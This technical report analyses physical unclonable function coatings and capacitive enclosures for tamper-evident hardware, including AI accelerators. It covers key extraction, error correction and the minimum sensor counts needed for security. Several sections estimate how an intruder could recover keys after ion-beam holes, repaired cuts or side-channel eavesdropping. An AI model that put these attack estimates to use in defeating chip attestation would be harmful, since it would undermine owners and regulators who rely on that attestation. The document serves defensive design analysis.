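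The chip's top metal layer, under the coating, contains 31 sensors. Each is a pair of aluminum combs with interlocking teeth, in a square 120 micrometers on a side, slightly wider than a typical human hair. The capacitance between the combs depends on which particles happen to lie above them. Someone measuring from outside the coating gets different values, because the capacitance is very sensitive to where the particles are relative to the sensor.

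The best particle size depends on the sensor and the level of measurement noise. If the particles are much larger than the gap between the teeth, neighboring sensors will vary too little. Skoric, Maubach and colleagues (2006), in *Information-theoretic analysis of capacitive physical unclonable functions*, modeled the sensor as a pair of parallel plates and found that the randomness in the coating grows with the number of particles that fit between them. But once measurement noise is significant, using more, smaller particles yields fewer usable bits, probably because every sensor measures nearly the same mixture and the noise hides the small differences that remain.

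By this model, each Philips sensor had about 6.6 bits of randomness. Noise reduced what the chip could actually use to three.

### Canceling temperature and voltage

The chip measures capacitance with an oscillator, a circuit that swings back and forth at a speed that depends on the sensor connected to it. It counts how many ticks of its clock pass during 1,024 swings. Call the count Cᵢ for sensor i, C₀ with no sensor connected, and C_ref for one sensor that the designers set aside as a reference. The chip then calculates

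(Cᵢ − C₀) / (C_ref − C₀).

The subtraction removes the circuit's own contribution, and the division cancels any factor that multiplies both capacitances equally. Suppose the counts are 1,500 for the sensor, 1,400 for the reference and 1,000 with nothing connected. Subtracting 1,000 from each of the first two leaves 500 and 400, a ratio of 1.25. If warming raises the capacitance of the coating by 10 percent, the sensor count becomes 1,550 and the reference count 1,440, and the ratio is still 1.25.

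This depends on the coating warming evenly. If one corner of the chip is much hotter than the corner with the reference sensor, the readings from the two corners change by different factors and the error remains.

In the experiments, Tuyls and colleagues also subtracted the average reading of all the sensors on the chip, because the sprayed coating was thicker on some chips than on others. As a side effect, the fingerprint becomes less sensitive to any change that affects every sensor equally, such as a uniform loss of thickness.

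### Turning capacitance into bits

Enrolment takes place at a fixed temperature. The manufacturer first measures many sensors to learn how their values are distributed. Let q(f) be the share of sensors with a value below f. A sensor that reads higher than 36 percent of the others has q = 0.36. Because q is a ranking, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even though the capacitances cluster around an average.

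The chip divides this range into L equal intervals and records the number of the interval in which each sensor falls:

I = ⌊L · q(f)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With eight intervals, q = 0.36 gives 2.88, so I = 2. Eight possible values make three bits.

Unfortunately, 2.88 is close to 3, and slight noise could push the next reading into the wrong interval. The chip therefore stores a correction that moves the reading to the middle of its interval:

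W = I + ½ − L · q(f).

Here W is 2.5 − 2.88, or −0.38. If a later reading is 3.04, the chip adds the correction and gets 2.66, which again rounds down to 2.

These corrections are stored in ordinary memory, where an intruder may be able to read them. A correction of −0.38 shows that the reading lay 88 percent of the way across its interval, but all eight intervals remain equally likely, provided the intruder doesn't know the distribution of capacitances better than the manufacturer does.

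Maringer and Hiller point out that corrections leak information if a designer chooses intervals that are equally likely to contain a reading but measures the corrections in raw capacitance. Most readings are near the average, so the intervals there are narrow and those at the extremes are wide. A large correction therefore shows that the reading was probably at one extreme. Tuyls and colleagues avoid this by applying the correction to the reading's rank rather than its capacitance.

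The chip next writes each interval number in a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so a reading that shifted from one to the other would change all three bits. In Gray code they are 010 and 110, so only one bit would change.

### Recovering an exact key from an inexact reading

After these steps, 30 sensors yield a 90-bit string that still differs slightly from one reading to the next, but a key has to be exact. The general solution is a fuzzy extractor, which has two procedures. Enrolment takes a reading and a random key and produces stored public data called helper data. Reconstruction takes the helper data and any sufficiently similar reading and returns the same key.

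Van der Leest's *Hardware Intrinsic Security, from theory to practice*, a slide presentation from a company that sells PUF technology, gives two conditions for such a scheme. The helper data must contain almost no information about the key, and the chance of recovering the wrong key must be very small.

Philips used an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair a limited number of wrong bits. Let X be the enrolled string, K the random key and c(K) the longer string that encodes it. The chip stores

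w = X ⊕ c(K),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Later the chip obtains a new reading Y and calculates

Y ⊕ w = c(K) ⊕ (X ⊕ Y).

The last term contains a 1 only where the two readings disagree. The chip therefore has the encoded key with a few wrong bits, which the code repairs.

In a toy version, the key is the single bit 1, and the code repeats it to give 111. If the fingerprint is 010, the chip stores 101. Suppose the chip later reads the fingerprint as 011, with one bit wrong. Comparing 011 with 101 gives 110, and a majority vote returns the key, 1. An intruder who finds the stored 101 can conclude that the fingerprint was either 010 or 101, which correspond to keys 1 and 0, but has no reason to prefer either.

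This protection uses up randomness. The toy fingerprint had three unknown bits and could protect only one bit of key. For M sensors with L intervals each, the longest possible key is

M · log₂L · [1 − h(p)],

where p is the share of wrong bits that the code must repair and h(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Strictly speaking, a random number generator supplies the key in this scheme, and the chip uses the coating to recover it. Because the helper data is public, anyone who recorded K or X during enrolment could later produce the key without touching the coating. Tuyls and colleagues prefer a version in which the chip treats K as a private key and outputs only the matching public key. In their alternative, the chip outputs K itself, and someone then destroys the circuit that output it.

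### Starting the chip

At the end of enrolment, a trusted party signs the helper data and the public key, and the chip stores the signatures. The public key needed to check them is part of the chip's wiring. Each time the chip needs K, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks the signature on the helper data, and shuts down permanently if the signature is wrong. This prevents an intruder from substituting altered helper data.
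2. It measures the sensors, applies the stored corrections and writes the results in Gray code.
3. It combines the resulting string with the helper data and repairs the errors, which gives a candidate key.
4. It calculates the public key that belongs to the candidate and compares it with the signed one. If they match, the chip can use the key. If they don't, it shuts down permanently.

If a chip deleted K after each signature and repeated these steps for the next one, it would check its coating every time it made an attestation.

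Permanent shutdown stops an intruder from taking one reading after another from a damaged chip, but it also means that an error destroys a good chip. According to Maringer and Hiller, designers of these systems aim for a failure rate of one in a million or one in a billion. If 10,000 AI chips each started once a day for five years, they would start about 18 million times. About 18 good chips would destroy themselves at a failure rate of one in a million, and probably none at one in a billion.

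The Philips work assumes the shutdown mechanism and the unalterable wiring but builds neither. An intruder who disabled the shutdown, perhaps by cutting a connection with a focused ion beam, could take as many readings as they wanted.

### Results from 36 chips

Tuyls and colleagues measured 30 sensors on each of 36 chips, using one more sensor per chip as the reference. On their scale, the standard deviation was 0.97 for repeated readings of the same sensor and 18.8 across different sensors, so the differences between sensors were about 19 times as large as the noise. Even so, dividing the range into more than eight intervals would have raised the chance of reading the wrong interval above 10 percent.

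The 90-bit fingerprints of two different chips differed in half their bits on average, as two random strings would. Repeated readings of the same chip differed in fewer than four bits, so a code that repairs four errors in 90 bits is enough. With p = 4/90, the formula gives a theoretical maximum of 90 × 0.738, or about 66 bits of key. One practical code the group mentions turns 63 of the 90 bits into a 45-bit key and leaves the rest for a second code.

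A 66-bit key is shorter than the 128-bit minimum that designers now normally want. Tuyls and colleagues calculate that a 128-bit key would need a 174-bit fingerprint, or 58 sensors. These would fit easily, since together they occupy less than one square millimeter.

A test on 36 chips is too small to establish a failure rate of one in a million, so it doesn't show how reliable the method would be in a product. The researchers also estimated the distribution of capacitances from the same chips they then tested the method on. The intervals might not fit a new batch of coating with a slightly different mixture as well.

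### Holes from an ion beam

An attacker would naturally use a focused ion beam on such a chip, because it can make a small hole in the coating and fill it with metal to make electrical contact with a wire underneath. Tuyls and colleagues used a gallium ion beam to make two square holes, each 100 micrometers wide, in the coating of one chip. The holes went only 1.5 micrometers into the 6-micrometer coating, but 14 of the 90 bits changed. The code can repair only four, so the chip would have failed its signature check.

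The damage also spread beyond the holes, because the beam leaves ions in the coating that change its electrical behavior some distance away. Each hole was smaller than a single sensor, but at least five sensors must have given different results, since each sensor supplies only three bits.

The group compared how much three kinds of hole changed the reading of the sensor directly beneath. The wide hole made with a gallium beam changed it by 40 units, about 40 times the normal noise. A hole of the same size made with an argon beam changed it by 28. A gallium hole only 15 micrometers wide, but 4 micrometers deep, changed it by 34, which is the most encouraging result because that hole covered less than 2 percent of the sensor's area. However, ion beams can make much narrower holes, and an intruder would try to use the narrowest one that worked.

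The damage has to reach more than one sensor to change the key. An attack that disturbed only one could change at most three bits, which the error correction would repair as if they were noise, and the chip would then produce the correct key despite the hole in its coating. Large changes in a sensor's value can also have little or no effect on the bits. In a Gray code of this kind, the highest and lowest intervals differ by only one bit, and a sensor already in the lowest interval will usually stay there however far its value falls.

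*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* describes the same conflict between tolerating environmental changes and detecting attacks in its larger enclosures. Checking individual measurements before correcting them can reduce this conflict. A 34-unit change in one sensor should be easy to recognize when the noise is about one unit. *Attack Detection with Coating PUF* (2008), a patent application published by the European Patent Office, covers the use of enrolled measurements to detect tampering with a device, though the stored values would have to stay secret.

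### How many keys remain

Besides revealing a hole, the coating must prevent the intruder from working out the original key. Tuyls and colleagues consider an intruder who makes a hole, starts the chip and uses a probe to capture the reading from the damaged coating. The chip shuts down permanently, but the intruder now has a string that resembles the original fingerprint and can use it to search for the key on another computer.

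For a fingerprint of n bits, they estimate the number of keys that the intruder must try as

N ≈ 2^(n · [h(χ) − h(Rα)]), with χ = α(1 − ε) + ε(1 − α).

Here α is the share of bits that noise flips, ε is the share that the damage flips, and Rα is the share that the code can repair. The combined error rate χ is the chance that noise or damage, but not both, flips a given bit, since two flips cancel out.

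The formula divides the number of possible original strings, about 2^(n·h(χ)), by the number of nearby strings that the error-correcting code treats as equivalent, about 2^(n·h(Rα)). The possible originals are those that differ from the intruder's reading in the expected number of places. The intruder needs to try only one key for each group of equivalent strings.

For the 128-bit key, n is 174. The group takes α as 1/30, Rα as 4/90 and ε as 11/90, the midpoint of its range for ion-beam damage (8/90 to 14/90). It reports that 2⁵¹ keys would remain.

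These inputs give a larger number. The combined error rate is 0.147, so h(χ) is 0.603, while h(Rα) is 0.262. Multiplying the difference by 174 gives 59.3, so the intruder would face about 2⁵⁹ keys, over 300 times the published figure. A fingerprint of 150 bits would give 2⁵¹, so the published figure may be left over from an earlier choice of length, but that is a guess.

Both numbers are far smaller than 2¹²⁸, and a search through either is now practical. The table shows how long 1,000 graphics cards would take to try every key. In the faster case, each card tests 10 billion keys a second, roughly what a high-end card can do with a simple hash function. In the slower case, each test requires a public-key calculation, and a card completes 10 million tests a second.

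| Bits changed by the damage | Keys to try | Faster test | Slower test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 90 | about 2⁴⁵ | 3 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Published figure for 11 of 90 | 2⁵¹ | 4 minutes | 2.6 days |
| 11 of 90, recalculated | about 2⁵⁹ | 20 hours | 2.3 years |
| 14 of 90 | about 2⁷² | 16 years | 16,000 years |

The intruder would need somewhat longer than these times, because listing the right candidates also takes work. The formula also assumes that the intruder captures the whole damaged reading, which Tuyls and colleagues call a worst case. On the other hand, the owner of an AI data center may have far more than 1,000 suitable chips. The intruder also has some control over ε, because a smaller hole does less damage. The top row is therefore a better guide for a designer than the average. For the 90-bit chips that Philips made, the formula gives about 2³¹ possible keys, which one graphics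 card could try in less than a second.

An owner who recovered the key could sign false reports on another computer, without the ruined chip. More sensors would make the key harder to recover. By the same formula, a fingerprint of about 375 bits, from 125 sensors, would leave 2¹²⁸ possible keys after average damage. Leaving that many after the mildest damage in the range would take about 167 sensors, which would occupy 2.4 square millimeters. Using more recent mathematics, Maringer and Hiller find that 128-bit security requires at least 459 measuring cells at three bits each in a practical case based on a foil around a circuit board. They think their results can be adapted to chip coatings, though the number would change with the noise and the kind of attack.

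### The back of the chip and other gaps

The coating covers only the front of the chip. Tuyls and colleagues left open whether it could also protect the back, through which an intruder can reach the circuits by removing silicon. This is a serious gap for AI accelerators, because manufacturers usually mount large processors face down, with the back toward the cooler. The coating would lie on the side that is already hard to reach, thousands of solder connections would have to pass through it, and the exposed back would be unprotected. Other sensors might help. *Using Embedded Temperature Sensors to Detect Package Tampering* (2025) proposes sensors on the chip that detect when someone has opened its package.

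The sensors' coverage of the front is also limited. All 31 Philips sensors occupy less than half a square millimeter, while a large accelerator chip can measure several hundred. Ion-beam damage spreads, so a sensor can detect some holes beside it, but a designer would have to find out how far away it can detect them before leaving gaps between sensors. More sensors would also take up space in the top metal layer, which large chips need for distributing power.

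An attacker might also get the key without making a hole in the coating, by using a side-channel attack. This measures something that a working circuit gives off unintentionally, such as radio signals or variations in its power use. Tuyls and colleagues were still investigating whether their measuring circuit leaked in this way, and said that nobody had yet reported a leak. The design gives some cause for concern because the speed of the oscillator is itself the secret measurement. If an attacker could pick up that speed with an antenna for each sensor in turn, they would have the fingerprint and could use the public helper data to compute the key from it. The coating would be intact, so an inspector would find nothing wrong.

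### Products without a coating

Philips started researching PUFs in 2001. By 2006 it thought them promising enough for a business unit, which became the separate company Intrinsic ID in 2008. The coating does not seem to have become a commercial product. Van der Leest's presentation for the company lists it among several kinds of PUF and gives its drawback as "Expensive to produce". A chipmaker has to add a step and a new material to its production line, although Skoric and colleagues had described PUFs as a cost-effective way to store keys, and Tuyls and colleagues stressed how easily the coating sprays on.

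Intrinsic ID's products instead use static RAM that the chip already has. When this memory receives power, each cell settles at one or zero depending on small accidental differences between its transistors. In van der Leest's example, about 10 percent of the bits change from one start to the next. This is noisier than the Philips coating, but memory cells are so small that the designer can use thousands of them. Van der Leest describes a design that needs about one kilobyte of memory for a 128-bit key and has a failure rate below one in a billion even if 21 percent of the bits are wrong. The helper data uses the same mathematics as for the coating.

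Intrinsic ID says its technology secures more than 500 million chips. This is good evidence that a chip can reliably recover a key from random physical variation, but it is little evidence about coatings, because an intruder can make a hole in the package without disturbing the static RAM cells that the key comes from. Static RAM gives each chip its own identity and keeps the key out of storage while the power is off, but it does not provide a lasting record that someone opened the chip.

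### Later coatings

*Fabrication and Characterization of 2-Bit per Capacitor as Functional Structures* (Biba, Boche and colleagues, 2022) returned to random layers on the chip, mainly to defend against counterfeits. The researchers mixed aluminum particles into liquid glass, spread the mixture on a silicon wafer and dissolved the particles, which left random holes. Inside a hole, a metal electrode on top comes within 5 nanometers of the silicon, compared with about 200 nanometers elsewhere, so the area of the holes largely determines the capacitance. With titanium dioxide as the thin insulating layer, the capacitance ranged from 2 to 98 picofarads. Such large differences are much easier to measure than those in earlier coatings.

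Biba and colleagues tested three wafers with 49 chips each and 195 capacitors per chip, taking two bits from each capacitor to form a 390-bit string for each chip. Their best error rate at two bits per capacitor was 0.21 percent, compared with about 3 percent for Philips. They present two bits per capacitor as a first for coating PUFs, but Tuyls and colleagues had taken three in 2006.

The comparison of error rates is biased toward the newer chips, because Biba and colleagues measured them with a precise laboratory meter at 25 °C, while the Philips chips relied on built-in measuring circuits. The newer chips have no such circuit yet and have yet to be tested for aging or at other temperatures. Their capacitors also use the silicon as one electrode, so a version that could lie on top of a working chip would need a different structure. The experiments did not include an attack, and it is still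 unknown whether a small hole would change the fingerprint.

Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology tried a much cheaper material in *Glitter PUF*. They poured clear resin mixed with glitter over a circuit board that carried a small camera and five lights, then closed it in a lightproof box. The camera photographs the glitter from inside the resin. Software keeps the most stable parts of the picture, corrects small errors and hashes the result into a key. When the prototype went through 23 temperature cycles between −10 and 60 °C, the picture changed at first and then stabilised, so the researchers recommend enrolling a device only after temperature cycling.

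They then drilled holes from 0.1 to 3 millimeters wide and report that even the smallest produced a wrong key, but the hole may not have caused the error. A picture taken just before the drilling matched the reference about as badly as the one taken after the 0.1-millimeter hole. With one of the other settings, the match worsened sharply at around 1 millimeter, which is better evidence that the camera detected the hole. The prototype averaged 20 pictures for each reading, with exposures of 20 to 55 seconds each, so a check took at least six minutes.

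## Envelopes whose electrical properties form the key

A coating protects one chip, but an intruder may succeed by attacking the memory chips, power circuits or wiring beside it. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Society in Germany therefore applied the same principle to a film that encloses a whole circuit board. *B-TREPID* (2018) describes their battery-free envelope, whose mesh of electrodes supplies the key that decrypts the device's software.

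According to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, the envelope is 18.5 by 9 centimeters and about 0.3 millimeters thick, and it wraps around a case containing the board. It required a custom manufacturing process, whereas Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, used the ordinary process for flexible circuit boards. Their version has one cover for the top of the board and another for the bottom, and a barrier inside the board blocks access from the sides. They aimed for protection comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2. Most of the published evidence concerns the top cover, because the researchers measured 115 top covers and only 50 envelopes.

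### Crossing electrodes

Each cover is 14 centimeters square and has five conductive layers. One layer contains 16 transmitting electrodes and the next contains 16 receiving electrodes, with 12 micrometers of plastic between them. A grounded copper shield on either side keeps out interference, and the fifth layer carries the connections.

The electrodes zigzag across the whole cover, so each transmitting electrode crosses each receiving electrode about 1,800 times. Each crossing is a capacitor of about 27 femtofarads (quadrillionths of a farad), and the crossings between one transmitting and one receiving electrode add up to about 50,000 femtofarads, or 50 picofarads. The 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes form 256 such pairs.

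The randomness in these covers comes from ordinary manufacturing imperfections, whereas Philips had to mix random particles into its coating. Etching leaves the copper slightly rough and uneven, so no two covers have exactly the same capacitances. The useful differences are only about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the total capacitance. Larger differences tend to affect neighboring electrodes alike, so they are easier to predict.

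The circuit removes what neighboring electrodes have in common by measuring them in pairs. It sends an alternating voltage to one transmitting electrode and the exact opposite voltage to its neighbor. The two signals mostly cancel at the receiving electrode, and the strength of the remaining current is

I = 2πf · V · (C₁ − C₂),

where f is the frequency, V is the voltage, and C₁ and C₂ are the two capacitances. If they are 50.03 and 50.00 picofarads, the circuit measures only the difference of 0.03. If warming raised both capacitances by 1 percent, the difference would barely change, from 0.03 to 0.0303. Pairing the transmitting electrodes halves the number of readings, from 256 to 128.

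This method also avoids a possible weakness of the Philips chip, whose oscillator frequency depended on the secret capacitance. The cover's signal is always at 33.3 kilohertz, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from its frequency. The secret is in the strength of a current of a few billionths of an ampere, which flows behind a copper shield.

A full set of readings takes about 38 milliseconds. At start-up the circuit averages ten sets, which takes 384 milliseconds and reduces noise by about 70 percent. The measuring system draws 175 milliamps, enough to empty a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery in under six hours. This is acceptable because the circuit runs only when the device is on. The researchers later built a measuring chip 5 millimeters square that takes 16 readings at once but is less accurate.

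### Turning 128 readings into a key

The circuit reports each reading on a scale from −10,000 to +10,000 points. Readings from different covers have a standard deviation of 2,241 points, and the noise after averaging is 39 points. The software first sorts the readings into eight groups of 16, one for each pair of transmitting electrodes, and subtracts each group's average from the readings in that group. This removes most of the effect of temperature, which tends to shift a whole group together.

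It then divides the scale into intervals and stores a correction for each reading, as the coating chip did. Immler and colleagues used intervals of equal width, so every reading has the same tolerance for noise. They allowed 3.29 standard deviations of noise and 130 points of temperature drift in each direction:

2 × (3.29 × 39 + 130) ≈ 517 points.

They rounded this to 500, which gives 40 intervals, each about 6.6 femtofarads wide. Losing one of the 1,800 crossings would change a reading by 27 femtofarads, or about four intervals.

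Equal widths make some intervals easier to guess than others, because readings near the average are the most common and fall in the middle intervals. Each reading contains 4.18 bits of information on average, but only 3.46 bits if an intruder always guesses the most likely interval. By the stricter measure, the whole cover contains about 443 bits. That is more than the 128 bits in the key, but error correction and damage both reduce it.

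### Checking at start-up and watching afterwards

At start-up, the circuit sends a test signal through every electrode in the cover to check for breaks and shorts, then measures the capacitances and rebuilds the key from them. This detects any large enough hole made while the power was off.

The start-up check can't stop an intruder who drills into the device while it is running and copies the key from working memory, so the circuit keeps measuring. It compares each reading with the first one it took, and also limits how much a reading may change from one measurement to the next. In between, it repeats the test for breaks and shorts, and measures the full capacitance of each electrode combination as well as the differences. If any full capacitance differs from the average of them all by more than 15 percent, the circuit raises an alarm. As long as it detects no problem, it sends a constantly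 changing "heartbeat" signal to the rest of the device. The device erases its secrets if the signal stops, whether because the circuit raised an alarm or because an intruder cut the wire.

Monitoring alone would also miss an intruder who switched the device off, altered the board and closed the cover again, because the monitor would use the altered cover as its baseline at the next start. Rebuilding the key first ensures that the monitor starts from the cover the manufacturer enrolled.

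An alarm also has to leave a permanent mark. If it cleared only the working memory, and the hole was too small to change the key, the device would rebuild the same key at its next start and an inspector would see no sign of the attack. Immler and colleagues suggest that the device blow internal fuses or destroy itself in a similar way. In case the intruder cut the power, it would need enough stored energy to finish, but that energy would have to last only a moment rather than years.

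### Holes, repairs and X-rays

Immler and colleagues designed the cover to detect holes at least 0.3 millimeters wide. The electrodes and the gaps between them are each 0.1 millimeters wide, so a 0.3-millimeter hole must cut at least one electrode in both layers. This is about as fine as commercial meshes get. The envelope around the IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758, leaves up to 0.3 millimeters between conductors. A Hewlett-Packard module with conductors and gaps of 1 millimeter still passed at Level 4.

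One cut changes many readings because each electrode contributes to many of them. Losing a transmitting electrode spoils all 16 readings of its pair. Losing a receiving electrode spoils one reading in each of the eight pairs. The smallest possible loss is one electrode of each kind, which spoils 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 of the 128 readings, or 18 percent, because one reading belongs to both sets.

The group drilled several covers and counted how many readings moved far enough to land in a different interval.

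| Damage | Readings changed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole, first cover | 127 |
| One 0.3 mm hole, second cover | 47 |
| Two 0.3 mm holes | Almost all |
| One 5 mm hole, with the electrodes repaired | 18 |
| One 0.3 mm hole, with the electrodes repaired | 8 |

The break test alone would have caught every unrepaired hole that cut an electrode, and the researchers had to switch it off to continue. The two repaired holes are more worrying because both would have passed this test, and the smaller one left 120 of the 128 readings in their original intervals. The full capacitances still showed clear damage in both cases, which is a good reason to measure them as well as the differences.

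The researchers gave the attacker two advantages. They partly repaired the 5-millimeter hole before fitting the cover, which a real intruder could not do, and they used the cover's actual readings to choose the location of the small repaired hole. However, they tested only one example of each kind of damage, so the results don't provide a detection rate. The 2019 design also lacked a finished error-correcting code, and Immler and colleagues did not test a complete key generator. They inferred from the number of changed readings that the key would have been wrong.

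Damage also has to destroy more readings than an intruder can guess, even one who has captured all the surviving readings. Guessing 23 lost readings at 3.46 bits each means searching about 80 bits, which would take nearly 3,000 years on 1,000 graphics cards that each make 10 billion guesses a second. The 18 readings changed by the large repaired hole amount to 62 bits, which the same cards could search in about a week. The eight changed by the small one amount to 28 bits, which would take far less than a second. Immler and colleagues accept that this last search is feasible but doubt that anyone could capture the other readings through a single hole that small.

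The surviving readings may also help someone guess the missing ones. In a separate analysis with 32 intervals, someone who knew all the readings around a missing one still had about 3.1 bits left to guess. A reading contains more than that on its own, so neighboring readings are not completely independent.

An intruder might try to learn the fingerprint by X-raying the cover, without making a hole. The group tested this with a system that makes two- and three-dimensional images. The X-rays passed through the copper shield, but the images showed only the mesh's regular pattern and gave no useful information about the readings. Each reading depends on thousands of crossings, so small errors in measuring them from an image would add up. The researchers had only one X-ray system to try, and a better one might reveal more.

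They had not yet tested needles that touch the electrodes. They pointed out that even a very good probe adds more than 20 femtofarads, over ten times the noise in a single reading. But the circuit is designed to ignore capacitance between the electrodes and the grounded shield, which is tens of thousands of times larger. A probe's extra capacitance might have little effect on the reading, and only an experiment could settle this.

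### Surviving heat without hiding a hole

A useful cover has to produce the same key at different temperatures and after years of use. Immler and colleagues tested one measuring circuit and three covers in a chamber at temperatures from −20 to +60 °C. Typically, no more than three to five readings fell in the wrong interval, compared with at least 23 when a cover had an unrepaired hole.

They also aged some covers by repeatedly exposing them to 90 °C at 85 percent humidity and drying them at 110 °C. Most readings returned to within 30 points of their original values. The exceptions were in the folded flaps at the edges, where the material had expanded with no potting to hold it in place. They did not age the measuring circuit, so these results apply only to the covers.

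The error-correcting code has to correct readings changed by heat and age, but it can also correct readings changed by tampering. Suppose the code can correct five wrong readings, which is enough for the device to work throughout the temperature test. The small repaired hole changes eight readings, so the key is wrong and the device fails its next inspection. If some devices lock up on very hot days, the designer might switch to a code that corrects ten. The hot devices then work again, but the code also corrects the eight readings changed by the hole, so a device with a hole in its cover derives the correct key and signs valid reports. An intruder can also bring the device to the temperature at which the manufacturer enrolled it, so that none of the code's capacity is used to correct errors caused by heat.

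Error correction can also shorten an intruder's search. Any code that can correct five errors in unknown places can also fill in ten missing readings if their places are known. All covers have the same layout, so the intruder knows which readings a hole has destroyed. They would need to guess only 13 of the 23 lost readings, and the code would supply the other ten. This reduces the search from 80 bits to 45, which would take the same 1,000 graphics cards a few seconds.

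The temperature results may also be too optimistic. Immler and colleagues based the 130-point allowance for drift on one group of 16 readings that they considered representative. *The Wiretap Channel* reports much larger changes in the same data. Between 20 and 60 °C, most readings moved by up to 700 points and one by as much as 1,500, even after the group averages were subtracted. An interval extends only 250 points on either side of the enrolled reading, so changes of this size could cause many more than five errors. A designer would then need wider intervals or a stronger code, and either would make small holes harder to detect.

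A designer can make an ordinary PUF more reliable by discarding the least stable readings and building the key from the others. On a cover, this creates blind spots, because damage that affects only the discarded readings no longer changes the key. A more promising method is a limited-magnitude code, which corrects a reading only if it has moved to a neighboring interval. Heat tends to cause small changes in many readings, while a cut electrode causes large changes in some of them, so the code can correct much of the effect of heat without correcting the effect of a cut. It helps less against a careful repair that brings the readings nearly back to normal.

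### Two receivers of one noisy signal

*The Wiretap Channel* takes its name from a problem that the information theorist Aaron Wyner studied in 1975, in which a sender transmits a message to a friend and an eavesdropper receives a noisier copy of the signal. Wyner showed that a suitable code can let the friend read the message while the eavesdropper learns almost nothing, as long as the sender mixes in some random data.

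For the cover, enrolment corresponds to the transmission. The honest device corresponds to the friend, and it receives the enrolled fingerprint with changes from noise and temperature. The intruder corresponds to the eavesdropper, whose copy also contains the damage from the hole. An ordinary error-correcting code is designed only for the friend, but a wiretap code uses the difference between the two copies.

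The researchers chose a polar code, which combines 128 equally noisy positions so that some become very reliable and others almost useless. They simulated 100,000 fingerprints, with and without a hole, to find out which positions the device and the intruder could each read. The code puts a fixed value in the positions neither can read, random data in those both can read, and the secret in those only the device can read.

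With eight intervals, the device could read 102 positions, and the intruder could read 22 of these. At three bits each, the 102 positions hold 306 bits, the length the paper gives for the secret. The 22 positions hold random data and add nothing to what the intruder has to find, so at most 240 bits are hidden. The paper estimates the intruder's remaining uncertainty at 100 bits. At 20 °C, the better of two decoding methods produced the wrong key about once in a million attempts.

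The same simulations quantify the conflict between reliability and security. A stricter limit on reading errors makes an untampered device more reliable, but it discards positions that would have stopped an intruder. If the designer accepts positions that the device misreads up to 1 percent of the time, the estimated security is 158 bits. It falls to 131 bits if the error rate must be below one in 10,000, and to 100 bits if it must be below one in a million.

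The code is designed only for temperatures from 5 to 35 °C, whereas the 2019 tests covered −20 to +60 °C. The narrower range suits an HSM in an air-conditioned room, but the inside of an AI server gets much hotter.

### How many readings a cover needs

Maringer and Hiller dispute the estimate of 100 bits. A hole that destroys 23 readings, each worth three bits, deprives the intruder of at most 69 bits, and no code can increase that loss. They also calculate that 100-bit security would require at least 389 readings, while the cover has 128. The 2022 scheme could therefore reach 100 bits only if the intruder were at a greater disadvantage than in their model.

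In practice the intruder may be worse off, since a single unrepaired hole in the 2019 tests changed 47 readings in one case and 127 in the other. But a designer can't count on this, because the intruder will look for a place where the damage is small and may be able to work out how the cut affected readings that it only shifted.

Maringer and Hiller consider an intruder who makes one hole and taps the wire that carries the finished readings, before the software turns them into a key. The intruder gets only one set of readings, because the device then detects the damage and locks itself. They calculate two numbers for each design. They show that no code of this kind could be both reliable and secure below the first number, and that a suitable code exists at the second, although someone still has to construct it. The table gives both numbers for a security level of 128 bits and one wrong key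 per million attempts.

| Intervals per reading | Minimum if a hole destroys 18% | Known to be enough at 18% | Minimum if a hole destroys 10% | Known to be enough at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,038 | 1,938 | 1,902 | 3,645 |
| 4 | 606 | 1,399 | 1,117 | 2,664 |
| 8 | 459 | 1,508 | 850 | 3,178 |
| 16 | 420 | 2,194 | 779 | 5,502 |

The existing cover falls far short in every row, mostly because of simple arithmetic. If a hole destroys 18 percent of the readings and each holds three bits, the intruder loses an average of 0.54 bits per reading across the whole design. Hiding 128 bits therefore takes at least 128 / 0.54, or about 237, readings.

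Most of the increase from 237 to 459 comes from a simplification in the model, which gives each reading an independent 18 percent chance of being destroyed. In the model, a hole can therefore destroy far fewer than 18 percent of the readings by chance. On the real cover, a 0.3-millimeter hole always cuts an electrode in each layer and destroys at least 23 readings. Maringer and Hiller acknowledge the difference but consider their results fairly accurate. The true minimum may be lower than 459, but even 237 is nearly twice what the cover has.

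Using more intervals extracts more information from each reading, so the theoretical minimum keeps falling. But the number known to be enough is lowest, at about 1,400, with four intervals, far fewer than the 40 in the 2019 design. Coarse intervals are also easier to build.

Coarse intervals also help against an intruder with better instruments. Maringer and Hiller consider one who makes more holes, destroys twice as many readings, and measures the surviving electrodes directly, as often as they like and without noise. With four intervals, about 1,400 readings are still enough. With 16 equally likely intervals, the number known to be enough rises to nearly 6,000. Narrow intervals need more error correction because the honest device often misreads them, and that correction also helps the intruder, who reads them perfectly.

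Greater reliability raises the minimum only modestly. With eight intervals, going from one wrong key in a million to one in a billion raises it from 459 to 539. But these calculations include only random measurement noise and assume that the designer has already compensated for aging and temperature, including the large shifts at 60 °C.

The size of the hole has a much larger effect. If it destroys 10 percent of the readings instead of 18, the minimum nearly doubles, from 459 to 850. This makes it hard to improve the cover by adding electrodes. Doubling them to 32 in each layer would give 512 readings, but a hole that still cut only one electrode per layer would destroy 32 + 16 − 1 = 47 of them, or about 9 percent. The minimum would then be above 850, so 512 readings would be too few.

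The electrodes therefore need to be narrower as well as more numerous, so that a hole of the same size cuts several. Maringer and Hiller think this is feasible. Some factories can already make lines 25 micrometers wide, a quarter of the width in the 2019 covers. However, finer lines break or touch more often during manufacture and raise the cost.

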